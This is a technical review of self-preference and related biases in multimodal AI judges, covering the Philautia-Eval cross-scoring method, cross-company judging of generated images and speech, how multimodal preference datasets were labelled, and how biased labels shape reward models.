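A model that rates its own answers highest may be biased, or it may write the best answers. Researchers try to tell these apart by cross-scoring, in which several models answer the same questions and each model scores all the answers. In the largest such study of multimodal judges, all twelve models rated their own image captions more favourably than the other judges' scores would predict, though GPT-4o's self-preference was among the weakest. There is much less evidence on judges that rate pictures or speech from their own company's models, and most of it shows little favouritism.

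### Why a high score for oneself is not enough

The usual test for self-preference subtracts the average score a judge gives other models' answers from the average it gives its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a paper on text judges, points out that an unbiased judge can get a positive result simply because its answers are better. It proposes comparing the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of each answer. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 8 on average and a rival's 6, the gap is fair if the gold scores are also 8 and 6, but it is entirely self-preference if both gold scores are 6.

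Two findings on images are weak evidence of bias because neither comparison adjusted for the quality of the responses. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while an early Gemini model treated all sources alike. Lee and colleagues looked back through their main experiments for cases where a model had judged its own responses. They found three such models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B), which tended to score their own responses higher.

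### How Philautia-Eval works

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) used a method called Philautia-Eval, which estimates a caption's quality from the scores of judges other than the one being tested. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with ten human-written captions of the photograph as a reference and once without. The resulting dataset, SelfEval-Cap, contains 1,296,000 scores.

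The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them into a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. These averages are hard to compare directly. DeepSeek-VL2 gave captions 0.819 on average and Molmo gave them 0.490, so a high score from DeepSeek-VL2 means less. Some models also write better captions than others. Philautia-Eval removes both differences in two steps:

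$$u_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\operatorname{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})} \qquad\qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_j(u_{ij})}{\operatorname{sd}_j(u_{ij})}$$

$\Phi_{ij}$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to captions by model $i$. Normalisation then takes two steps. The first subtracts each judge's average score and divides by that judge's standard deviation. The second does the same for each model's captions, across the judges who scored them. The resulting diagonal entry $\tilde{\Phi}_{ii}$, the philautia score, is positive if a model places its own captions higher than the judges do on average.

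An invented example with three models shows what the steps do. These are the average scores:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Judge A's scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so its 0.90 becomes 0.71. Standardising every column in this way gives:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
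|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.00 | −1.22 |
| C | −1.41 | −1.22 | 0.00 |

Standardising each row of that table gives the final result:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.22 | −1.32 |
| C | −0.85 | −0.55 | 1.40 |

Model A gave its own captions 0.90, the highest score in the original table, but its philautia score is −1.41. The other two judges placed A's captions even further above their own average scores, so A favoured its captions less than they did. Model C gave its own captions only 0.50, less than A and B gave them, but its philautia score is 1.40. C is a strict judge, and it ranked its own captions in the middle while A and B ranked them last.

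### All twelve models favoured their own captions

The table gives the philautia scores of eleven of the models. The twelfth, Phi-3.5-Vision, also had a positive score in both settings.

| Model | With reference captions | Without reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
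| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

If the twelve scores were independent and each was as likely to be negative as positive, all twelve would be positive only about once in 4,000 tries. They aren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

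GPT-4o's bias was comparatively low. With reference captions, it was the only model whose score for itself was within one standard deviation of the average score it gave all twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for itself was more than two standard deviations from its average. Without references, GPT-4o's score roughly doubled but was still the third lowest of the twelve. The results without references are more relevant to preference labelling, because developers labelling new outputs often have no reference captions.

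References lowered self-preference in some models and raised it in others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Koyama and colleagues advise designing them carefully.

#### Favouring related models

The bias may extend to related models. Four of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, build on language models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Nine of the 12 entries in which one of these four judged another were positive. This is only suggestive, because nine or more would be positive about 7 per cent of the time if positive and negative entries were equally likely.

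Without references, LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors slightly over itself, with entries of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT, 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.26 for itself. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image encoder to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision trained on image descriptions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT model had written.

Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee neutrality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 come from different companies but strongly favoured each other's outputs. Koyama and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping training data or similar standards, but they can't check because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained GPT-4o.

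### What the philautia score can't settle

No human scored the captions in SelfEval-Cap. Philautia-Eval measures quality by the judges' average judgement, so a judge that is right when the others are wrong looks biased. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro may describe a detail in a photograph that smaller models miss, and then correctly give its own caption a high score. The other judges would score the caption lower, and Gemini's philautia score would rise. This explanation is less convincing for InternVL2.5-8B, a much smaller model that has the highest philautia score.

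Cross-scoring can also underestimate a model's self-preference. If several other judges share the model's preferences, their scores raise the average for its captions and make its self-preference look smaller. DeepSeek-VL2 favoured GPT-4o's captions, which would have lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score. Human scores for even a few thousand of the captions would show how much either error matters.

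One judge with unusual scores can distort a whole row. LLaVA-1.5's entry for Qwen2.5-VL's captions was −3.25, the lowest in the table. An outlier like that widens the spread of the row, and dividing by the spread shrinks all the other entries. Excluding LLaVA-1.5 raised Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score from 0.49 to 0.93, so Qwen2.5-VL probably wasn't the least biased model after all.

The score doesn't measure bias in points either. In the invented example, the judges nearly agreed about A's captions, yet A still got −1.41, the lowest score possible with three judges. With twelve judges the limit is about 3.32. InternVL2.5's 3.02 means that it stood well apart from the other eleven, but the gap could be large or small on the original scale. InternVL2.5 also gave extreme scores to other models, favouring captions by LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision and marking down those by GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision,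 so some of its apparent bias towards itself may just reflect a general tendency to score differently from the other judges.

Finally, the study covers only one-sentence captions. Self-preference could be stronger in longer answers, where a model has more room to show its own style, but Koyama and colleagues have not yet tested the method on question answering or other tasks.

### Judging pictures and speech from the same company

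In generation tasks, the judge and the generator are often different models from the same company. Patel and colleagues, for instance, had one Gemini model grade outputs that another Gemini model had produced using tools. Few studies test whether such judges favour outputs from their own company's models, and most of those tests are short checks in papers on other topics.

*VIF-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest check of whether judges favour their own outputs. Its 1,241 tasks require an image generator to combine reference pictures and follow drawn instructions such as boxes and arrows. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same images from 1 to 10.

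| Generator | Company | GPT-5's average score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 |

Both judges ranked the generators in the same order. OpenAI's lead was 0.35 points with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.70 with Gemini, whereas favouring their own companies would have made it larger with GPT-5. Nano Banana is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that produces images, but this very close relationship gave it no visible advantage with Gemini as the judge.

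Two other benchmarks swapped the judge and compared the rankings. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), two Google generators and one from OpenAI stayed in the top three when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as judge, although the models just below them changed places. Both judges used checklists that Gemini had written, so the swap could not remove any preference built into the checklists. *IGenBench* (2026) had judges from Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI assess infographics from ten generators, and the rankings from every pair of judges had a correlation of at least 0.95. OpenAI's judge ranked GPT-Image-1.5 fourth, one place lower than Google's judge did.

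Stable rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard, but they don't rule out a modest bias. With ten generators, a judge could move its own company's model up two places, pushing two others down one place each, and still have a rank correlation of 0.96 with an unbiased judge.

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, studied single accept-or-reject verdicts. Image editors added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs from car cameras, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each result was realistic and otherwise faithful to the original. Gemini accepted 74.4 per cent of the edits by Google's model, while the other two judges accepted 98.1 per cent. Gemini was strict with nearly every company's edits. Its acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the other judges' for Google,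 35 below for OpenAI and 15 below for Alibaba, so it wasn't unusually hard on its own company, although Ruck and colleagues call its verdicts on Google's edits self-critical.

The reported figures for GPT-4o conflict. In one set, it accepts about 86 per cent of OpenAI's edits, in line with the three-judge average. In another, GPT-4o and Claude have a combined rate of 97.5 per cent on the same edits. If both figures were right, Claude would have accepted more than 100 per cent of the edits. The comparison is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o is impartial.

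There is even less evidence for speech. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini rated role-played dialogue from several speech models, including two versions of GPT-4o. Gemini's ratings generally matched people's, while GPT-4o's ranking of the models differed slightly from the human ranking. People also preferred the GPT-4o voices to those of the other models, so a high rating from GPT-4o for those voices would not by itself indicate bias. There appears to be no equivalent of Philautia-Eval for speech.

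#### A case where the ranking reversed

Favouritism was much easier to see when the judges had written the text themselves. *EduIllustrate* (2026) tests models on explaining school problems with written steps and diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored explanations of the same 20 problems. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Explanations by | GPT-5's score | Gemini 3 Pro's score | GPT-5's score minus Gemini's |
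|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |

GPT-5 came last of these five models when Gemini was the judge and first when it judged itself. *EduIllustrate* concludes that both judges favour themselves but Gemini does so far less, because it scored its own explanations 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, while GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. That comparison ignores GPT-5's greater generosity as a judge. It scored the three models from neither company 4.7 points higher on average than Gemini did. If that is the normal gap between the judges, similar amounts remain unexplained, about 16 points for GPT-5's explanations and 14 for Gemini's.

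Two judges are too few to determine how much of the 16 points comes from GPT-5 overrating its own work and how much from Gemini underrating it. Either way, a developer comparing the two models with one of these judges would get a result that depended heavily on which judge they chose.

### Why a model might prefer its own outputs

The most common explanation is that a model likes wording it would have used itself. When it writes a caption, it picks words to which it gives a high probability. When the same model later judges the caption, those words still have a high probability, and the judge may mistake familiarity for quality. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity:

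$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text $y$, and $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the judge assigns to the token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the preceding tokens. Text has a low perplexity when the judge assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a study of text, compared eight models with human raters and found that GPT-4 in particular overrated its own answers, even though nothing in the prompt identified them as its own. Koyama and colleagues cite this work as evidence that judges overrate likely (low-perplexity) text. They propose that this bias carries over to judges that also see an image, but they did not test whether perplexity explains their results.

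A newer text study casts doubt on familiarity as the full explanation for self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity, where self-preference should have disappeared if familiarity were the only cause. It measured self-preference as a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03, close to no bias, on health questions. The results for less familiar outputs are inconclusive because they included few of the judges' own.

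A rival explanation is that much apparent self-preference reflects real quality. A strong model both writes good answers and recognises them, so it should often rank its own first. This is a serious objection to studies that only compare a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for others, including the two early findings on images. The objection is weaker against cross-scoring, which controls for any quality that all the judges recognise, but a strong judge may still see merits the others miss.

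In some published examples, however, models gave their own captions scores that were clearly too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, though there was no beekeeper. It then gave the caption a perfect score, 0.239 above its average, while most other judges scored it below their own averages. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and also rated its caption highly.

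Such cases also suggest a cause unrelated to wording. A model that misreads a photograph when writing a caption will probably misread it again when judging, so the false caption will seem accurate. Researchers could test this by putting the same mistake into captions in another model's style. If the judge accepted those too, the cause would be its misreading of the photograph rather than a preference for its own style. This could also help explain why judges showed little favour towards pictures from their own company, since producing those pictures involved neither the judge's wording nor its reading of a photograph, but the image studies are too small to confirm it.

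### Pooling judges

If each judge favours its own outputs, combining several should dilute the effect. Koyama and colleagues built such a pool, Pomms, by adding judges one at a time and using a simple regression to weight their scores so that the total matches human ratings of captions. They set the weights on 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula collection, then tested the pool on 3,298 others from Nebula and on the older Flickr8k-Expert set.

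The table shows how agreement between the judge and the human raters changed as the pool grew, measured as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100. Kendall's tau is based on the number of caption pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Judges in the pool | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
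|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| Adding InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Adding Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

Koyama and colleagues chose the pool of five because its philautia score was closest to zero. The score for GPT-4o's captions was 1.08 when GPT-4o judged them and 0.23 when the pool did. For InternVL2.5's captions, it fell from 3.03 to 0.34. The pool was roughly as accurate as GPT-4o, agreeing with people 0.3 points more on Nebula and 2.5 points less on Flickr8k-Expert. The pool of three agreed with people more on both sets and would be cheaper to run, so it is the better choice for a developer who can accept slightly more bias.

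The drop in philautia scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because Philautia-Eval defines zero as the average view of the judges. Any broad average of those judges will score close to zero, and an equal mix of all twelve standardised judges would score exactly zero on every model, however biased its members were. The agreement with human raters is better evidence that pooling is harmless, but it doesn't establish that the pool is fair to each model. The pool of five included both DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-OneVision, yet it still had a score of 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2's captions and overcorrected to −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision's.

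A panel drawn mostly from one developer, like the one Pu and colleagues used, could still favour that developer's models as a group. An easier precaution is to leave out any judge related to the model being graded. Ruck and colleagues recalculated their ranking this way, and the order of the editors didn't change.

Self-preference can decide the label of a preference pair when one output comes from the judge's own model and the other from a different model. If both come from the judge's own model, a general bias toward that model helps them equally and can't decide the winner, though the judge may still pick the output with more familiar wording.

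## Dataset records: who labelled any-to-any preference data, and what was checked

Whether a judge's bias reaches preference data depends on who labelled the data and how. Developers usually publish an account of how they built a dataset. These accounts show where bias could have entered and which checks are missing, but finding out how many labels are wrong would require judging the pairs again.

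Two well-documented preference datasets cover several media. People and models jointly labelled align-anything-200k, while GPT-4o wrote 69,000 of the 317,000 labels in Omni-RewardData without human help. Neither dataset's developers describe showing the labeller each pair of responses in both orders or controlling for length.

### How people and models labelled align-anything-200k

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents align-anything-200k as the first human preference dataset to cover text, images, audio and video. Its roughly 200,000 items fall into eight tasks. In four, a model answers in text about a text, an image, a video or a sound. In the other four, it produces an image, a video, a sound, or a mixture of text and images. The researchers took prompts from 24 existing datasets, improved them with models such as GPT-4o, and collected outputs from 27 models.

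The labellers scored each output from 0 to 3 on several criteria and gave reasons. Three criteria apply to every medium: whether the output follows the prompt, whether it obeys logical and physical rules, and how rich it is in information. Others depend on the medium, such as clarity for text or natural motion for video. Each output also has "language feedback", a written critique with suggestions for improvement.

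GPT-4o assisted with text and images, and Gemini-1.5-Pro with video and audio. Ji and colleagues chose them as the best annotators then available for those media. The human team had 45 members, or about 4,400 items per person if each item went to one person. A pair of generated videos needs 14 scores, seven per video, so annotators had a strong incentive to accept a model's draft if they could see one.

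#### Where bias could enter

Self-preference could affect three of the eight tasks. GPT-4o and three open models generated candidate answers about images. For questions about video and audio, Ji and colleagues list only Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as answering models. Whenever a pair compared these two, Gemini helped to judge its own answer. Gemini was also much stronger than the Qwen model, so a high win rate would not prove self-preference. Neither labelling model appears among the generators of images, videos and sounds.

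The rubric creates a second risk by rewarding detail directly. In the earlier example of three oranges, the answer "Three." might score 3 for following the prompt, 3 for obeying rules, 0 for information and 3 for clarity, a total of 9. The longer answer, which counts four oranges, might score 1, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 10. If the overall preference was based on these totals, the wrong answer would be preferred. Ji and colleagues don't explain how they combined the scores, so this may not have happened. Rewarding detail is reasonable when both answers are accurate. But people who followed the same rubric could make the same mistake, so involving them does not remove the risk.

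Position bias is harder to assess because it is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the labelling model saw the outputs in a fixed order, in random order, or one at a time. A fixed order would have let position bias into the scores unchecked. Random order would have spread the resulting errors over both outputs, and scoring each output alone would have avoided the problem.

### The published agreement figures

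To test consistency, Ji and colleagues drew 100 pairs at random from each task and had ten annotators compare the outputs. The table shows the percentage agreement with and without language feedback.

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Text and image to text | 62.5 | 70.5 |
| Text and video to text | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8 | 68.6 |
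| Text to image | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Text to video | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| Text to audio | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7 | 68.3 |

The passage introducing these figures is headed "Human and AI Agreement Analysis", but they are captioned as human preference agreement. They most likely measure how often the annotators agreed with one another.

Agreement is low for every task except text. With two options that each win half the time, guessing produces 50 per cent agreement, so 58.7 per cent for generated audio corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.17, compared with about 0.46 for text. If the figures measure agreement between two annotators, and all the audio pairs were equally hard, each annotator disagreed with the consensus on about 29 per cent of those pairs. A judge that always gave the consensus answer would then match a single annotator only about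 71 per cent of the time.

Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on every task except text, where it made almost no difference. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the finer detail in written feedback. That is plausible if each annotator wrote a critique before choosing, since writing one requires a closer look at the outputs. But if the annotators all read the same critique, they may have agreed more because it steered them in the same direction. Both people and models wrote feedback for the dataset, so a model could have written the shared critique. Without knowing who wrote the feedback and when the annotators saw it, we can't treat the increase as a gain in accuracy.

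Ji and colleagues' separate comparison of human and AI preferences matters most for judge bias, but they present it as a chart and give no percentages in the text. They conclude that AI can partly replace human judgement and does well on some medium-specific criteria, but that it is less consistent with people when a task involves more than text. They also report 66.4 per cent agreement between people and a judge model, but they trained that model to assess how well different media fit together, and it did not label the dataset.

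Even an exact rate of human-AI agreement would leave open the main question of whether label errors are random or systematic. If the models agreed with people on 65 per cent of pairs, the errors in the other 35 per cent could be random, or they could all favour the same feature. Breaking the rate down by which output was longer, which came first and which model produced each would help to tell the two apart.

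### Joint annotation as a safeguard

Joint annotation can mean different procedures. In one, a person judges each pair without seeing the model's verdict, and a second person settles any disagreement. In another, a person sees the verdict and confirms or corrects it. In an invented example, a model mislabels 20 of 100 pairs, each with two possible labels. People working blind each make independent errors on 15 per cent of pairs, while reviewers who see the model's verdict correct half of its errors and leave its correct verdicts alone. The first procedure would leave about 7 wrong labels on average, and the second would leave 10.

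| Outcome per 100 pairs | People judge blind | People review the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong labels that repeat the model's error | 6 | 10 |
| Final labels that match the model's verdict | 84 | 90 |

Reviewing the model's labels leaves more errors than labelling blind but produces higher agreement with the model, so high agreement may only mean that people deferred to the model. The result depends on how alert the reviewers are. If they caught two thirds of the errors, they would do slightly better than people labelling blind, and at a lower cost.

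Some evidence suggests that people defer to a model's verdicts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, people accepted GPT-4V's verdicts more often than independent human labels agreed with them, though close pairs may explain part of the gap.

Ji and colleagues don't state whether people saw the model's scores first, how often they overruled them, or whose view prevailed in a disagreement. Human involvement probably removed some errors, particularly obvious ones, but it's impossible to tell whether it removed systematic ones. The phrase "human preference dataset" overstates the human role, since two models helped to produce the labels.

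### Omni-RewardData and models that check models

Jin and colleagues built Omni-RewardData to train reward models. They took about 248,000 pairs from existing datasets and created another 69,000, each with a written criterion.

| Task | Pairs from existing datasets | New pairs with a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text answers about images | 133,124 | 28,178 |
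| Generated images | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Generated video | 11,795 | 0 |

The set contains no audio, and less than 4 per cent of it is video. Jin and colleagues still use it to train a reward model that also judges audio, so the model's preferences about audio must come from data on other media or from its original training.

Omni-RewardData combines labels from people and models. People labelled the 52,944 existing pairs of generated images, which come from HPDv2 and EvalMuse. Open models labelled the 83,124 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of answers about images. Together with the 69,000 new pairs, these bring the model-labelled share to at least 48 per cent. The labels therefore have different sources of error, and a bias in one part of the collection may be absent from another.

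To create the new pairs, Jin and colleagues sampled two outputs from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o write a preference that would favour one of them, and the matching label. For instance, GPT-4o might write that the answer should be easy for a beginner to follow, and mark the simpler answer as chosen. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B then checked whether the label fitted the preference. The researchers describe no human check of these labels. They report an agreement score of 0.701 for human annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement), but only for their benchmark.

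Jin and colleagues included the three checking models to limit GPT-4o's systematic biases. They argue that checking a label is easier than writing a criterion, so a weaker model can still catch GPT-4o's mistakes. This should work well for random errors. Suppose GPT-4o gets 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and a pair survives only if all three checkers accept it. If each checker independently accepts 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones, fewer than 1 per cent of the surviving labels will be wrong. But if the wrong labels all come from a bias that the checkers share, such as a preference for detail that the image contradicts, the checkers will accept every one of them. About 13 per cent of the surviving labels will then be wrong, more than before the check, because the filter has discarded only correct labels.

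The main concern is therefore the biases that different models share, and the earlier experiments found that judges from several developers favoured the more informative answer. One of the checkers is also a smaller model from GPT-4o's own developer. The researchers could have tested whether the checkers relied on the text by repeating the check without the image. If the three models had accepted nearly the same labels without it, their approval would be weak evidence that the chosen answer was true to the picture.

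Written criteria offer some protection against length bias. If the criterion is brevity, a label that favours the shorter answer is correct, and a reward model trained on the pair learns to follow the criterion instead of always preferring length. But GPT-4o also chose which criteria to write. If it called for thorough answers far more often than brief ones, the dataset would favour long answers even though every label was correct for its criterion. Counting how often the longer output won would reveal this imbalance, but checking individual labels would not.

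### VLFeedback and the reuse of older data

Omni-RewardData also contains 12,311 pairs based on VLFeedback, an earlier dataset in which GPT-4V labelled answers about images. VLFeedback is now mainly of historical interest, but its practice of labelling with a closed commercial model became common.

*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) criticises VLFeedback and two similar datasets for giving the labelling model no reference answers. It also says their methods suffer from position bias and a bias towards certain styles of text, and concludes that the resulting preferences are low quality. The criticism about reference answers is convincing, because a judge without one has to check each claim against the image, which many judges do poorly. The claim about bias is weaker evidence than a swap test on VLFeedback's own pairs would be, because it comes from a short review of earlier work in a paper that proposes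 a competing method.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) reuses about 28,000 of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled for Omni-RewardData, including those based on VLFeedback, for a reward model that judges answers about video. A developer who trains on the newer collection therefore relies on judgments from GPT-4o, which newer judges have surpassed, and would have to trace the data through two or three papers to find this out.

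### Preference data from 2026

Three datasets from 2026 cover fewer media than align-anything-200k, but it's easier to tell where their labels came from. The table compares them with the two larger sets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Other work by models in building the data | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| align-anything-200k | People with GPT-4o or Gemini-1.5-Pro | The same models wrote some candidate answers | Human involvement, and an agreement test on 800 pairs |
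| Omni-RewardData, new pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o also wrote the criteria | Three other models checked the labels |
| VUP-35K | Questions with known answers | Several models wrote the candidate answers | The known answer replaces a judge's opinion |
| CMI-Pref-Pseudo | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni also described some reference recordings | A separate set has human labels |
| VAPref-10K | People | Qwen models wrote the prompts | No model chose the winner |

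*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* introduces VUP-35K, a dataset of 35,000 pairs of answers about video, each with its reasoning. The researchers sampled repeated answers from several models to questions whose correct answer was already known, so they needed no human annotators. This removes most of the opportunity for self-preference or verbosity bias to decide a label. However, *DT2IT-MRM* points out that methods of this kind check the final answer but not the reasoning. A model that misdescribes the video and then guesses the right option could supply the chosen output. The method also works only for questions with a definite answer, so it can't replace a judge for matters of taste.

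*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) covers generated music and keeps its human and model labels in separate sets. People labelled CMI-Pref, while Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts audio, labelled CMI-Pref-Pseudo for musicality and for how well each clip followed its prompt. The model-labelled set contains 178 hours of reference audio, compared with 49 in the human-labelled set. Keeping the sets separate is an advantage over joint annotation because a developer can train on each and compare the results, or leave out the model's labels.

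However, Qwen3-Omni's two roles may conflict. Some prompts included a recording whose style the new music should follow, and Qwen3-Omni described it in words for music generators that could not accept recordings. If Qwen3-Omni mistook a slow waltz for a march, the generator would probably produce a march, and Qwen3-Omni might then mark it as a good match by repeating the mistake.

*VA-Judger* (2026) describes VAPref-10K, a set of human preferences between videos generated together with their sound. Qwen3.5-Omni captioned 10,173 real clips from sources such as YouTube and films, and another Qwen model rewrote the captions as prompts. Any sound that Qwen3.5-Omni missed would be absent from the prompt, but this wouldn't favour either output. Some pairs compare outputs from two generators, Ovi and LTX-2. Others compare two outputs from the same generator, so a reward model can't get them right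 by learning to recognise the better generator. The researchers moved 4,390 easy pairs into a separate set, so VAPref-10K consists mostly of close comparisons, where human labels are likely to be noisier.

### Correcting a dataset after labelling

Later users can correct some imbalances. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) drew 30,000 pairs of answers about images from align-anything-200k. It stratified the sample by which models wrote the answers and by the position of the preferred one, to control how often each combination appeared. Balancing the positions stops a reward model from learning that the first answer is usually better.

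Balancing does much less to correct labels that are already wrong. Suppose a labeller judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly, with the better answer first in 40 of them, and picks the first answer in the other 20, which is right half the time. The first answer then wins 60 pairs, and 10 of the 100 labels are wrong. If a researcher balances the set by keeping all 40 pairs that the second answer won and a random 40 of the 60 that the first answer won, about 7 of the 80 remaining labels are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

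Both align-anything-200k and Omni-RewardData are public, so other researchers could run some of the missing checks. They could count how often the longer answer won, and how often Gemini's answers beat Qwen's on video and audio. If the original labelling model is still available, they could also have it judge a sample again with the outputs swapped or the image removed. To separate bias from real differences in quality, people would have to label a sample of the same pairs without seeing the existing labels or the names of the models.

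## Training experiments: what biased labels do to the models trained on them

A judge's bias reaches a new model in stages. The judge's verdicts become labels, the labels are used to train the new model through a reward model or direct preference optimisation, and the new model's outputs change. Researchers have measured the judges' errors in detail, and for answers about images they have measured what reward models learn from preference data. Evidence on the final outputs comes from image generators, text models and one early vision-language model. For any-to-any models, researchers can still only infer that a judge's bias ends up in the outputs.

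### Random and systematic label error

The damage depends on whether the wrong labels cancel out. Suppose people prefer the answer with a certain feature in a share $p$ of pairs, and a labeller then reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. In the resulting data, the feature wins in a share

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.68 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, then $p'$ is about 0.61. The preference looks weaker but keeps the correct direction as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. Collecting more pairs doesn't restore its strength, but it helps a reward model distinguish the weakened preference from noise.

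Position bias becomes this kind of error if the developer randomises the order of the outputs. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 59 per cent of the time. With random order, models A and B each win half of their comparisons. If the developer's script always lists A first, A wins 59 per cent, and a reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes A's outputs, such as their phrasing or choice of colours. Even with random order, position bias makes the labels less informative about small differences in quality, because it mostly affects close pairs.

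Randomising the order of the responses does not remove a judge's preference for length, detail or a particular model's style. The resulting errors all favour the same kind of response, so training on a larger dataset only strengthens the wrong preference. A judge's reliance on text usually has the same effect.

### A worked example with GPT-4o's preference for detail

Zou and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in about 82 per cent of the pairs from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, while people chose it in 68 per cent.

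Now imagine a Bradley-Terry reward model that can see only which answer is more informative. It gives that answer a reward of $w$ and the other a reward of 0. The best fit to the labels is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that the more informative answer wins. The table compares three sets of labels. The middle row is an imaginary judge that makes as many errors as GPT-4o but makes them at random.

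| Source of the labels | More informative answer wins (%) | Learned weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68.0 | 0.75 |
| Judge with random errors | 55.9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 1.49 |

Both judges agree with people on about 66 per cent of pairs, but one cuts the weight on detail by two thirds and the other doubles it. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which way a dataset will push a model.

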